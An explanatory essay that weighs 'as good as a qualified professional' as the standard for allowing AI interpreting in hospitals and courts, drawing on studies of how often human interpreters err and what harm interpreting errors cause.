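# Using qualified human professionals as the standard for deploying AI: the case of interpreting

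## What does it mean to require that AI be as good as a qualified professional?

Interpreting means translating speech live from one language into another, and machine interpreting means having software do it. People who decide whether software may do such work often allow it once it performs as well as a qualified human. Suppose a patient who speaks Amharic is leaving hospital after surgery at nine in the evening. The nurse has to explain which tablets to take and how often, which ones to stop after a week, and what kind of pain means coming straight back. The nurse could phone an interpreting service and hope that someone is free, ask the patient's adult daughter to help, or use an app that translates the explanation into spoken Amharic. The hospital must decide whether to allow the app.

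Hospitals are close to making this decision. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a trial of real-time AI translation, initially in ten languages, across an Australian hospital network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home. Accurate translation is especially important at discharge. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) links misunderstandings at discharge to medication errors and needless return visits, and cites a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language got their discharge instructions in it.

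Human interpreters can be scarce. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) describes a county health system in California with 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages. Coverage is weakest overnight, and some emergency patients speak languages that the outside telephone service can't provide. Haynes puts the cost of a telephone interpreter at roughly $2 to $5 a minute, or $40 to $100 for a twenty-minute discharge conversation.

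*§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires American hospitals that take federal money to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpreting. Such a hospital could not simply replace the interpreter with the app. Anyone who wants to change this law needs a test for when the app is ready, and "as good as a qualified professional" is the obvious candidate.

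### Four rules under one phrase

Requiring that AI be as good as a qualified professional can mean at least four things. Under an exam rule, the ward may use the AI if it reaches the cut score, the lowest passing score, on the test that the profession uses to admit people. An average rule requires the AI to match the typical working interpreter. A best-performer rule requires it to match the top of the profession. An alternative rule requires it to do no worse than whatever would happen without it, rather than meet a fixed professional standard. The alternative might be a professional on the telephone, the daughter interpreting, or the nurse miming.

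Each rule uses a different comparator, meaning the person or arrangement that the AI has to match. A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the task. The acceptability threshold is the level of performance or risk at which a hospital or regulator allows the AI to be used. "As good as a human" sets the threshold equal to the baseline, but a regulator could instead demand half the human error rate.

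AI researchers also disagree about which people to measure AI against. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with human cognition, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, uses 24 experienced researchers, has at least two of them attempt each task, and takes the best attempt as the baseline. Neither baseline works well for interpreting on the ward. Most educated adults speak no Amharic, so almost any working app would beat them. The best of several attempts is too high a standard, because no single interpreter meets it every evening. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can suggest there is one standard or average human capability, when people's abilities vary widely.

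Some invented figures show how much the four rules differ. An interpreting error counts as consequential here if it could change a diagnosis, a treatment, a piece of evidence or a legal decision. Suppose someone has counted these errors per 100 spoken discharge instructions, and suppose exam performance converts to the same scale, which is a generous assumption. The app makes 5 consequential errors per 100 instructions.

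| Comparator | Consequential errors per 100 instructions | Does the app, at 5, meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest candidate who still passes the exam | 8 | Exam rule: yes |
| Average professional | 4 | Average rule: no |
| Best professionals | 1 | Best-performer rule: no |
| Patient's daughter | 15 | Alternative rule: yes |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this app performs at the level of a certified interpreter, even though it is worse than the average one. If 1,000 patients each receive ten instructions, the app makes 500 consequential errors, average professionals make 400, and relatives make 1,500. Replacing relatives with the app therefore prevents 1,000 errors, while replacing professionals with it adds 100.

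Under the alternative rule, whether an app passes also depends on who is available at the time. At noon, when the telephone service answers, the app fails because it is compared with a professional who makes 4 errors per 100. At nine in the evening, when the service is unavailable, the same app passes. In a language it handles badly, say with 12 errors per 100, the app would fail the exam but still beat the daughter. The exam rule can also be stricter than a comparison with the average interpreter. NAJIT's *Interpreter Certification Tiers* (2021), from the American association of court interpreters and translators, puts the pass rate of the US federal court exam below 20%. Where most working interpreters have never passed an exam that hard, a system could match their average performance and still fail the exam.

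Which rule fits depends partly on what the AI is for. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that software for detecting skin cancer must outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but that a lower performance may be enough if it only supplements a visit to the general practitioner. By the same reasoning, an app that replaces the telephone interpreter on the ward must meet a higher standard than one the nurse opens only when no interpreter answers.

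### What interpreters do, and who counts as one

Interpreters work with speech and translators with written text. Hospital discharge often involves both a conversation and a printed sheet, though *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) notes that hospitals frequently provide written instructions only in English. The difference between speech and text matters because a person can correct a written translation before the patient sees it. Haynes reports that interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles now review Spanish discharge papers drafted by an AI, which takes them 5 to 10 minutes, whereas writing the translation took up to two hours. To review an AI's spoken interpreting, someone would have to stand at the bedside and check every sentence in both languages, and that person could interpret instead.

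Interpreters work in two modes. In consecutive interpreting, which is used for most bedside conversations, the speaker pauses so the interpreter can render what was said, which puts a heavy load on the interpreter's memory. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter has to listen and speak at once. Because the demands differ, skill in one mode does not guarantee skill in the other. Machine interpreting typically uses three programs in sequence. The first turns speech into text, the second translates the text, and the third reads the translation aloud. If the first program gets a word wrong, the error carries through to the translation and the spoken output.

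According to the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), the aim of accuracy is to enable the parties "to know precisely what each speaker has said". The related ethical principle covers both the content and the spirit of the message, taking cultural context into account. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, a study of outpatient consultations, cites earlier research in which trained interpreters also clarified medical information, mediated cultural differences and helped patients take part. An accuracy score does not measure most of this additional work.

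A certified interpreter has passed a recognised interpreting exam and holds the credential. A qualified interpreter meets a legal or institutional standard of competence, with or without an exam. For American health care, the eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions* requires a qualified interpreter to have proven proficiency in both languages, follow interpreter ethics, and be able to interpret accurately and impartially without changing, omitting or adding anything. That last requirement describes a flawless performance, but interpreters who formally meet the definition still make mistakes.

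Two recent tests of machine interpreting show how much the meaning of "qualified" can vary. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) used interpreters who were fluent bilinguals and had completed one of two four-week courses. None was certified by the National Board of Certification for Medical Interpreters. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared their English–Spanish app with certified medical interpreters. They tested whether the app was non-inferior, meaning that it fell short of the interpreters by no more than a margin agreed in advance. A claim that AI matched professional interpreters would therefore mean something different in each study.

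An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person who steps in to interpret, such as the patient's daughter or a bilingual cleaner. American hospitals may use an unqualified adult only as a stopgap in an emergency, or when the patient has asked for that person in private, with a qualified interpreter present, and the arrangement is appropriate. They may use a child to interpret only as a stopgap in an emergency.

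Federal courts use the label differently. U.S. Courts' *Interpreter Categories* puts certified interpreters at the top, then "professionally qualified" ones, who have, for instance, passed the United Nations interpreting test, and then "language skilled/ad hoc" interpreters, who have shown a court that they can do the job. The courts now offer the federal certification exam only for Spanish, having discontinued the Navajo and Haitian Creole exams. An exam rule modelled on federal certification would therefore provide no test for an app that interprets Amharic.

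### Why interpreting is a good test of the rule

Errors are easier to count in interpreting than in most professions, such as therapy or teaching, because an interpretation can be compared with the original. Feinberg and colleagues had professional translators put each interpreted passage back into English without seeing the original. Researchers then marked each result as correct, partially wrong or totally wrong, and a clinician judged which errors mattered medically. "Cyst" in place of "sciatica" counted as a medically meaningful error, but "fissure" in place of "laceration" did not, since both are tears in the skin. The method is imperfect because the back-translators can add errors of their own and only one clinician judged medical significance.

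Courts offer the same opportunity. Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, ran mock trials in English and Romanian and scored a machine's output, deducting one point for a serious error, half a point for a standard one and a quarter for a minor one. One sentence on the presumption of innocence lost 4.5 points. The machine translated the requirement that the evidence "satisfies you" as a requirement that it please you, which turned a legal standard of proof into a matter of taste.

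The federal Spanish exam begins with a written test. Candidates who pass it take an oral test of both modes of interpreting and of sight translation, which means reading a document aloud in the other language. Exams like this also help because they have explicit pass marks, so we can ask what a pass certifies and whether a machine's pass would certify the same thing.

### The case for the rule, and what it takes for granted

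There are good arguments for the rule. Hospitals already rely on interpreters when they send patients home, knowing that interpreters make mistakes. Jeffrey Miller, a director at a Californian health plan, told Haynes in an interview that human and machine interpreters are both fallible. If society accepts a given risk from a person, it is hard to see why it should reject the same risk from a machine, unless the machine differs in some other way that matters. The standard is also familiar to nurses and judges, who know roughly what a competent interpreter does but would learn little from a figure such as 96% accuracy alone. The law may not offer a more definite standard. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify a number.

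Demanding perfection could leave patients worse off. No interpreter is perfect, so a rule allowing no errors would exclude every machine, and the patient at nine in the evening would have the daughter or nobody to interpret. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, describes human interpreters as often scarce, delayed or costly. Feinberg and colleagues report that gaps in rural hospitals and community clinics lead staff to fall back on ad hoc interpreters. If an app makes 5 errors where a relative makes 15, rejecting the app and relying on the relative exposes the patient to more errors. Strictly, though, this argument supports the alternative rule. It doesn't justify requiring the app to match a professional when none is available, or accepting the app when a professional is available.

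To settle the ward's question, the rule also requires knowing how well human interpreters perform in conditions like the ward's, with a tired patient and a nurse in a hurry. That may not have been measured, in which case the 4 in the table is a guess, and so is any threshold based on it.

The credential also has to reflect performance. A hospital that writes "as good as a certified interpreter" into a contract is treating the certificate as a level of skill. But NAJIT notes that American states set different pass marks for court certification, some at 80% and others at 70% or less. The same performance can therefore pass in one state and fail in another.

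The standard also requires that equal scores mean equal risk. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, imagines a voice system that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery, does well on average and misses one red flag. Hussein argues that such a miss could rule out deployment whatever the system's average performance, because good results elsewhere should not offset it. The proposal is untested, but the worry behind it applies even when the AI and a human interpreter make the same number of errors. Braun and Singureanu warn that fluent machine output can hide serious errors of meaning. A wrong dose given in a confident voice gives the nurse and the patient less reason to check than a human interpreter's hesitation would.

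## How often do professional interpreters make mistakes?

The earlier table's figure for the average professional, 4 consequential errors per 100 instructions, was invented. Researchers have obtained real figures by recording medical visits and checking the interpreting line by line. Professionals typically made between a dozen and three dozen errors per visit. Many were trivial, but estimates of the share that could have affected a patient's care range from 2% to 53%. Anyone who uses professionals as the standard for AI needs to understand why these estimates differ so much.

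### Counts from recorded visits

Glenn Flores, an American paediatrician, led two of the best-known counts of interpreters' errors. In *Errors in medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences in pediatric encounters* (2003), he and his colleagues found 396 errors in 13 visits and reported a mean of 31 per visit. They judged that 53% of the hospital interpreters' errors could have had clinical consequences, compared with 77% of the ad hoc interpreters' errors.

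Nine years later, Flores, Abreu and Barone published a larger count in *Errors of medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences* (2012). They analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted in 20 of the visits, ad hoc interpreters did so in 27, and the other 10 had no interpreter. The researchers counted 1,884 errors and judged that 18% could have had clinical consequences. The share was 12% with professionals, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter.

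Training seemed to matter a great deal. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, and 2% of their errors were consequential. Those with less training made a median of 33, and 12% of their errors were consequential. Years of experience made no detectable difference. The 2% may come from just one or two consequential errors, though. The share for all professionals was also 12%, which is possible only if the well-trained ones made a small part of the errors, perhaps a tenth at most (assuming the researchers knew everyone's training). People who complete 100 hours of training may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how well they spoke both languages beforehand.

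In *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) studied adults rather than children. They recorded 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public hospital clinic in California. Professionals interpreted in person in 5 visits and by video in 22. An adult child of the patient interpreted in 4 visits, and a nurse with no interpreter training did so in 1. The professionals had taken a 40-hour course and passed an oral and written exam, and the same staff worked both in person and by video.

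The researchers divided the transcripts into text units, which are stretches of speech that end when the speaker pauses or someone else starts. A unit can be a phrase or several paragraphs. Coders who didn't know which kind of interpreter each transcript involved marked each unit as accurate or as containing one of six types of error. Two doctors then rated every error on a four-point scale, from clinically insignificant to highly significant. One error they rated highly significant changed two extra-strength Tylenol every six hours to two every four hours, which could bring the patient's daily dose to 6 grams.

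Professionals made errors in 25% of text units in person and 23% by video, while ad hoc interpreters made them in 54%. Most of the gap comes from omissions and from answering questions instead of interpreting them. Ad hoc interpreters left something out in 33% of units, about twice the professionals' rate, and answered a question themselves in another 16%, compared with 1% for professionals. Relatives who know a patient's symptoms may well answer because they think it helps.

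The professionals had no detectable advantage in avoiding substitutions, which replace what someone said with something that has a different meaning. They made substitutions in 4% of units, and the ad hoc interpreters did so in 3%. Substitutions were also the type of error that the doctors most often rated moderately or highly significant. In the Massachusetts recordings, by contrast, the professionals did better on a related error, false fluency, which means using a wrong or made-up word. It accounted for 14% of errors with professionals and 32% with ad hoc interpreters, according to *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of the hospital evidence. Training may improve word choice in some hospitals and not in others, but the samples are too small to tell.

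Patients and clinicians were poor judges of these mistakes. Patients in the Californian clinic gave in-person professionals and ad hoc interpreters the same average score, 3.4 out of 5. Clinicians gave the ad hoc interpreters 3.5 and the in-person professionals 3.1, but with five visits in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Still, a doctor who speaks no Spanish can't tell when an interpreter leaves something out, so a hospital can't establish its human baseline by asking staff whether they are happy with the interpreters.

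### Errors as a share of what?

Flores and colleagues' 2% is the share of errors that were consequential, so it doesn't measure how many errors there were. An interpreter who makes 100 errors in a visit, 2 of them consequential, has a consequential share of 2%. Another who makes 10 errors, 1 of them consequential, has a share of 10% but exposes the patient to half as many consequential errors.

Nápoles and colleagues published counts detailed enough to calculate several measures for the same visits. In the table, an error counts as consequential if the doctors rated it moderately or highly significant. The per-visit figures and the last row are approximate because they are calculated from the published counts and rounded percentages.

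| Measure | Professional in person | Professional by video | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 text units | 25 | 23 | 54 |
| Errors per visit | 26 | 19 | 64 |
| Share of errors that were consequential | 3% | 7% | 8% |
| Consequential errors per visit | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Consequential errors per 100 text units | 0.7 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Ad hoc interpreters made about twice as many errors per text unit as in-person professionals, and more than six times as many consequential errors per visit. They also made nearly four times as many consequential errors per visit as video professionals, although the share of their errors that were consequential was almost the same (8% against 7%). Some of these figures are uncertain. The in-person professionals' 3% share amounts to about four consequential errors in five visits, and the differences in share between the three groups were not statistically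 significant.

Suppose a hospital sets its acceptability threshold at the level of the video professionals and tests an app that makes 10 errors per visit, 2 of them consequential. The app passes on total errors per visit (10 against 19) but fails on consequential errors per visit (2 against 1.3) and on the share of errors that are consequential (20% against 7%). If the app made 30 more errors per visit, all of them harmless, that share would fall to 5% (2 of 40) and meet the threshold, but the patient would be in as much danger as before.

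The share of errors that are consequential is therefore a bad threshold, though it does describe how serious a typical error is. The number of consequential errors per visit is much closer to what a hospital cares about, but it rises with the length of the conversation. The ad hoc visits in California averaged 118 text units and the video visits 83, so some of the difference in errors per visit arose because people talked more in the ad hoc visits. Counting errors per text unit corrects for length, but the result depends on where the researchers divide the speech. Nápoles and colleagues counted only the most serious error in each unit, so a paragraph with three mistakes counted the same as a phrase with one.

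Popular accounts of these studies often mix up the measures. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* correctly gives the 2% as a proportion of errors. But it also reports that ad hoc interpreters make "nearly twice as many" potentially significant errors as trained ones, when the study compared the share of each group's errors that were potentially significant, 22% against 12%. The summary of Flores and colleagues on PSNet, a US government patient safety website, wrongly describes professionals as less likely to make errors at all.

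The published percentages give some reason to doubt that. If visits with professional interpreters, ad hoc interpreters and no interpreter had all averaged the same number of errors, 18% of all errors would have been consequential, which is the share the researchers reported. Other explanations are possible because of rounding and differences between the groups, but the professionals in those emergency departments seem to have made errors that were less serious rather than less frequent. If so, the claim in KFF Health News would be roughly right by luck.

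Medical Xpress' *Trained medical interpreters can reduce errors in care for patients* (2015) also misreports the Californian results. It says that the odds of a clinically significant error were about 75% lower with in-person professionals than with ad hoc interpreters, and that this difference was statistically significant. After adjusting for factors such as the complexity of the visit, Nápoles and colleagues estimated a difference close to zero. They label the estimate an odds ratio, but it is negative, which an odds ratio cannot be, so it is presumably a logarithm. When converted to an odds ratio, its interval runs from odds 65% lower with professionals to odds 2.5 times as high. The study gives good evidence that professionals make fewer errors overall, but much weaker evidence that they make fewer clinically significant ones.

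The rate of consequential errors depends on which errors count as consequential, as well as on the denominator. The 7% overall share in California includes only errors that the doctors rated moderately or highly significant. The average rating was 1.67 on a scale where 1 means insignificant and 2 means mildly significant, which implies that roughly half of all errors were mild. Counting mild errors too would raise the consequential share from 7% to between 50% and 60%, close to the 53% that Flores and colleagues reported for hospital interpreters in 2003. Where researchers draw this line could explain much of the range between studies, although the interpreters and patients also differed. A contract that requires an app to make no more consequential errors than a professional would have to define "consequential" and have the same people apply the definition to both.

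### Police interviews and court hearings

Nobody seems to have produced an equivalent count for real court hearings, but there is good experimental evidence on police interviews. *Interactional management in a simulated police interview* (Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk, 2020) tested 100 English–Spanish speakers in Sydney, some trained interpreters and others untrained bilinguals. Actors who didn't know which participants had training played a detective and a suspect in a drug importation case. Their script of 60 questions and answers lasted 25 to 30 minutes and included deliberate difficulties, such as legal terms and attempts to start a side conversation. *Interpreting in Interrogations and in Court* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2019) describes the set-up more fully.

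Everyone therefore interpreted the same interview, which avoids a problem with the hospital recordings, where professionals and relatives worked with different patients. The trained interpreters made far fewer errors and omissions. The gap was 1.98 standard deviations, about twice what researchers usually call a large effect. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a similar spread, the average trained interpreter did better than about 98% of the untrained bilinguals, and a trained interpreter picked at random would do better than a random untrained one about nine times out of ten.

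Content made up only 30 of the 100 points that markers could award. Detectives use reassurance, politeness and the suspect's name to build rapport, and interpreters can easily leave these out while getting the facts right. In one example, the detective made a polite request to ask the suspect what the police had found, and the interpreter translated only the question. Trained interpreters preserved 85% of these rapport-building details, and untrained bilinguals preserved 60%. This seems to be partly because many untrained people don't know what the job is. Only 57% of them saw their role as being neutral and reporting everything said, compared with 89% of the trained interpreters.

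Some other experiments have found little difference between interpreters and ad hoc bilinguals. Goodman-Delahunty attributes conflicting results in this field partly to studies that ignored how much training the interpreters had, and partly to tiny samples, with only six interpreters in one case. That seems plausible. If "interpreter" means anyone who is paid to interpret, the professional group may include people with no more training than the bilinguals they are supposed to outperform.

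The nearest thing to an error count for real hearings comes from Britain, where the Ministry of Justice pays The Language Shop to check the interpreters who work in courts and its other services. Sam Lingard, a director of the company, described the checks to a House of Lords inquiry (Public Services Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2024). Assessors usually sit in the public gallery and mark the interpreter against set criteria. They aim to cover 1% of bookings, or about 2,000 assessments a year. An interpreter who fails must then take a role-play assessment. Lingard said that the pass rate had risen from around 70% when the contract began, eight years earlier, to nearly 85%.

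Working interpreters fail about 15% of their assessments, and Lingard's evidence suggests that the standard for passing isn't especially high. He wanted the checks to do more to help interpreters improve, "rather than just identifying very poor performance". He also said that interpreters with lesser qualifications were more likely to fall short.

An interpreter can pass while making errors, just as a driver can pass a driving test with minor faults, so the 85% isn't an accuracy figure. The sample also isn't random, because assessors choose bookings where they have a decent chance of completing an assessment, give priority to interpreters they haven't seen recently, and stay out of closed courts. The company has spent years refining how it picks bookings, so some of the rise since the contract began could come from assessing different hearings. Outsiders can't check this, because the ministry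 publishes much less data than the company gives it. When peers asked for figures on how serious the problems were, Lingard said that the company had the data but that it was up to the ministry whether to publish it.

If a court adopted the average rule from these data, the AI would have to pass about 85% of the same assessments. This standard would be coherent but rather uncomfortable to explain to a defendant, because it would accept a fail in roughly one hearing in seven.

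### Fatigue, remote work and preparation

A human baseline also depends on the conditions in which people work. Interpreting is tiring, and the strain builds up. Goodman-Delahunty reports an experiment that tracked the pupils of 28 interpreters, because pupils widen with mental effort. They kept widening until the end of the simulated interview. Goodman-Delahunty recommends a break every 20 minutes, but the interpreted interviews in a related experiment lasted 22 to 44 minutes. The eye tracker measured only effort, so it is unclear how many extra errors the effort caused.

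Consecutive interpreting, with its heavier load on memory, took more effort than simultaneous. Interpreters spent 61% of their viewing time looking at their notes. They were also slightly less accurate in consecutive mode, averaging 67 out of 100 against 69 in simultaneous mode. Yet consecutive is the default in British, American and Australian police interviews.

The evidence on remote interpreting is mixed. In the Californian clinic, professionals made errors at almost the same rate by video as in person. IMIA, the International Medical Interpreters Association, summarises a study by Gany and colleagues in which the alternatives to remote simultaneous interpreting had a 12 times higher rate of potential medical errors of at least moderate significance. But those alternatives included ad hoc interpreters in the room, so the comparison mixes the effect of distance with the effects of training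 and of interpreting simultaneously. In the police experiments, interpreters in the room better preserved the speaker's pace, emotion and swearing. A detective or a jury could well draw conclusions from a suspect's swearing, even if it matters little for the facts.

Courts add difficulties that a clinic with a good video system may not have. In the Public Services Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Sabine Braun, a professor of translation studies who researches video interpreting, said that many interpreters find remote work more tiring, and that some studies show a loss of quality while others don't. She gave the example of a defendant who joins by video from prison while the interpreter sits in court. Many video systems don't let the interpreter whisper a simultaneous interpretation, as they normally would, and the lawyers often don't pause long enough. Interpreters then talk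 over people or squeeze a few words into the gaps, and the defendant misses some of what the court says.

Lack of preparation makes all this harder. Daniela Ford, who teaches translation technology at University College London, told the same session that interpreters often arrive in court without a briefing on the case. A colleague of hers was called at five in the afternoon about a job at nine the next morning. The job turned out to be over a solicitor's mobile phone, which the solicitor carried around to show her who was in the room. There don't seem to be good figures on how many errors a briefing prevents, but an interpreter who has never heard the names, dates and technical terms in a case would probably miss some of them.

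These conditions make it harder to say what the AI should match. Jaimin Patel, the managing director of The Language Shop, told the Public Services Committee that error rates must be higher when the sound equipment is poor, and that assessors have to allow for this because it isn't wholly the interpreter's fault. That is fair to the interpreter, but the defendant still gets the bad interpretation. If the purpose is to decide what patients or defendants should receive, the baseline should include poor audio and missing briefings, and the AI should have to cope with them too. A baseline of rested interpreters with clear audio would be higher, but many people don't get that service.

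### How far one professional differs from another

The gap between professionals can be as large as the gap between professionals and amateurs. Multiplying the median number of errors in the Massachusetts study by the share that were consequential gives a rough estimate of what a family could expect. With a well-trained interpreter, it is about one consequential error in every four visits. With a less trained one, it is about four in every visit, some 16 times as many. The true ratio could be a good deal smaller, because the calculation combines a median with a pooled percentage and the 2% for well-trained interpreters is uncertain for the reasons given above. But even by error counts alone, an app that made 20 errors per visit would do better than the less trained interpreters, who made a median of 33, and worse than the well-trained ones, who made 12.

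The police experiments show a similar spread under more controlled conditions. Accuracy scores in the comparison of modes had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of interpreters would score between roughly 57 and 79, and one in six would score below that range. Average scores for consecutive and simultaneous interpreting differed by only two points, much less than the variation between interpreters. Goodman-Delahunty reports that performance improved with the level of training, and recommends university-trained interpreters for police work.

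A hospital that wants its AI to match "the average professional" would therefore have to decide which professionals to include in the average. Including everyone it currently pays would be realistic, but a hospital with badly trained interpreters could then approve a worse app than a neighbouring hospital could.

Most of the medical figures are also old and come from Spanish interpreting. Nápoles and colleagues published in 2015 but made their recordings in the summer of 2005. Both studies led by Flores are older than most of today's video interpreting services. Since then, better training may have reduced errors, or remote work and staff shortages may have increased them. Spanish is also an unusually favourable case in the United States, because there are many Spanish speakers to recruit and established exams to test them. Interpreters in rarer languages may not perform as well.

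Recent research has started to look at other languages. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* (Ta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27 consultations in Wisconsin with patients who spoke Hmong, a language of Southeast Asia. Patients often described their pain by telling stories, and showed how bad it was by stretching, repeating or stressing words. Interpreters tended to summarise the stories and often failed to convey the emphasis, so the clinician could miss both details and distress. With only four interpreters and no overall error rate, the study can't show whether Hmong interpreting is less accurate than Spanish, but it does show a kind of loss that a count of mistranslated words would miss. Ta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which professional interpreters omitted medical information in 35% to 47% of encounters. These percentages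 use yet another denominator, the number of encounters, so a visit with one omission counts the same as a visit with ten.

The newest figure looks much better for professionals. Feinberg and colleagues found clinically significant errors in 4 of the 84 passages (4.8%) that qualified interpreters rendered in six languages. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. The interpreters also worked from recordings of doctors, with no patient to interrupt or answer, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do in a live consultation.

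Neither study measures how many consequential errors professionals make in a whole visit, so neither replaces the older counts. Even less evidence applies to the Amharic-speaking patient in the discharge example. Feinberg and colleagues included Amharic among their six languages, but the human baseline for it consists of 14 recorded passages, none from a discharge conversation between a nurse and a patient.

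## What harm do interpreting errors cause in medicine and law?

The people who rated errors in the Massachusetts and California recordings judged how each error might have affected the patient, whether or not it did. To know how much harm an error rate leads to, we also need to know how often such errors hurt someone.

An interpreting error has to go uncorrected and affect what someone does before it can cause harm. Suppose a nurse tells an Amharic-speaking patient to stop the blood thinner after a week, and whoever is interpreting leaves out "after a week". The nurse hears confident Amharic and the patient hears a complete sentence, so neither has any reason to suspect a mistake. Somebody might still catch it, for instance if the patient asks whether to throw the tablets away. Even if nobody does, the patient might not act on the error, perhaps because a neighbour reads out the label on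 the box. If the patient does stop too early, there could be no ill effect, or a clot could cause permanent brain damage.

Some errors are easier to catch than others. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review, lists examples from the 13 visits that Flores and colleagues analysed in 2003. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic taken by mouth, into both her child's ears. A pharmacist might well have corrected that. In another error, an interpreter left out a question about drug allergies. If the doctor asked it along with several others, nobody would notice the missing answer, and an allergic child could get the drug. Catching an error later also requires someone who can talk to the patient. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet describes a disaster that the pharmacy could have averted by offering help in the family's language.

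### The case of Willie Ramirez

The best-known case of harm from a mistranslation dates from 1980. *Tool Helps Hospital Staff Improve Communications for Patients with Limited English Skills* (Clancy, 2012) describes how Willie Ramirez, a healthy 18-year-old athlete, developed a sudden, intense headache and arrived at hospital in a coma. His Spanish-speaking family told the emergency doctor they thought he was "intoxicado". Among Cubans, the word can mean that someone feels ill from something they ate or drank, and Ramirez had eaten at a fast-food restaurant that day. The doctor took it to mean a drug overdose and treated him for one, but Ramirez was bleeding inside his brain.

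Nobody caught the mistake in time. According to *Health Law* (2007), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, no one in the emergency department spoke Spanish. Ramirez's 15-year-old girlfriend gave the doctor some information in English, and according to Clancy, this is why the family didn't ask for an interpreter. Her help may have made things worse by making an interpreter seem unnecessary.

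Accounts differ on whether the family objected. Clancy writes that they knew Ramirez didn't use drugs but were reluctant to challenge a doctor. Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016) quotes what his mother later told Gail Price-Wise, who researched the case. She remembered telling the doctor, in broken English, that there had been no alcohol or drugs and that a hamburger had "intoxicated" her son, the same word that had caused the misunderstanding.

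The doctors sent Ramirez to intensive care as a probable overdose. *Intoxicado*, a blog post by Canopy, a company that sells medical language tools, quotes Price-Wise's account of what followed. Nobody ordered a neurological consultation for two days, and Ramirez lost the use of his arms and legs. In the lawsuit, his side argued that he could have walked out of the hospital if a neurosurgeon had seen him earlier. *Evidence Summary*, a briefing from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, puts the cost to the hospital at $71 million.

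The word was not the only cause. Price-Wise notes that the physical examination also pointed to an overdose at first. The family was wrong too, so a perfect interpreter would have told the doctor that Ramirez had food poisoning from a bad hamburger. That would probably still have helped, because food poisoning is a poor explanation for a coma and the doctors would have had more reason to keep looking. Even in this famous case, it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the mistranslation. And since no professional was interpreting, the case illustrates the danger of doing without one but is little evidence of the harm that professionals' own mistakes cause.

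### Harm in hospital records and malpractice claims

Better evidence on actual harm comes from the reports that hospital staff file when something goes wrong. For *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals*, Divi, Koss and colleagues collected 1,083 of these reports from six hospitals over seven months in 2005, including 251 about patients with limited English. A nurse classified each report by what had gone wrong, why, and how badly it had hurt the patient.

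Incidents involving patients with limited English led to physical harm 49% of the time, compared with 30% for English speakers. The relative gap was wider for more serious harm. At least moderate harm occurred in 23% of incidents involving patients with limited English and 7% of those involving English speakers, calculated from the published counts. Severe harm and death were rare in both groups (8 of 222 incidents for patients with limited English and 11 of 794 for English speakers, leaving out reports with too little detail). Communication failures contributed to 52% of the incidents involving patients with limited English and 36% of those involving English speakers.

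These figures describe incidents that staff reported, so they don't show how often patients came to harm. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate without knowing how many patients spoke limited English, and the hospitals found it too burdensome to sort their admissions by language. Missed reports could also explain part of the difference in severity. If staff overlook minor incidents when they can't talk to the patient, the incidents they do report will be more severe on average. One hospital supplied 157 of the 251 reports, although the statistical tests accounted for differences between hospitals.

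The hospitals rarely recorded whether an interpreter was present, which is the biggest problem with using the study to judge interpreters. The study's category "questionable advice/interpretation" covers care that departed from accepted practice and staff who misunderstood each other's directions. A nurse's misreading of a colleague's instructions would be included even if everyone involved spoke English. The category applied to 11% of incidents involving patients with limited English and 3.5% of the others, but this difference is not direct evidence of bad interpreting.

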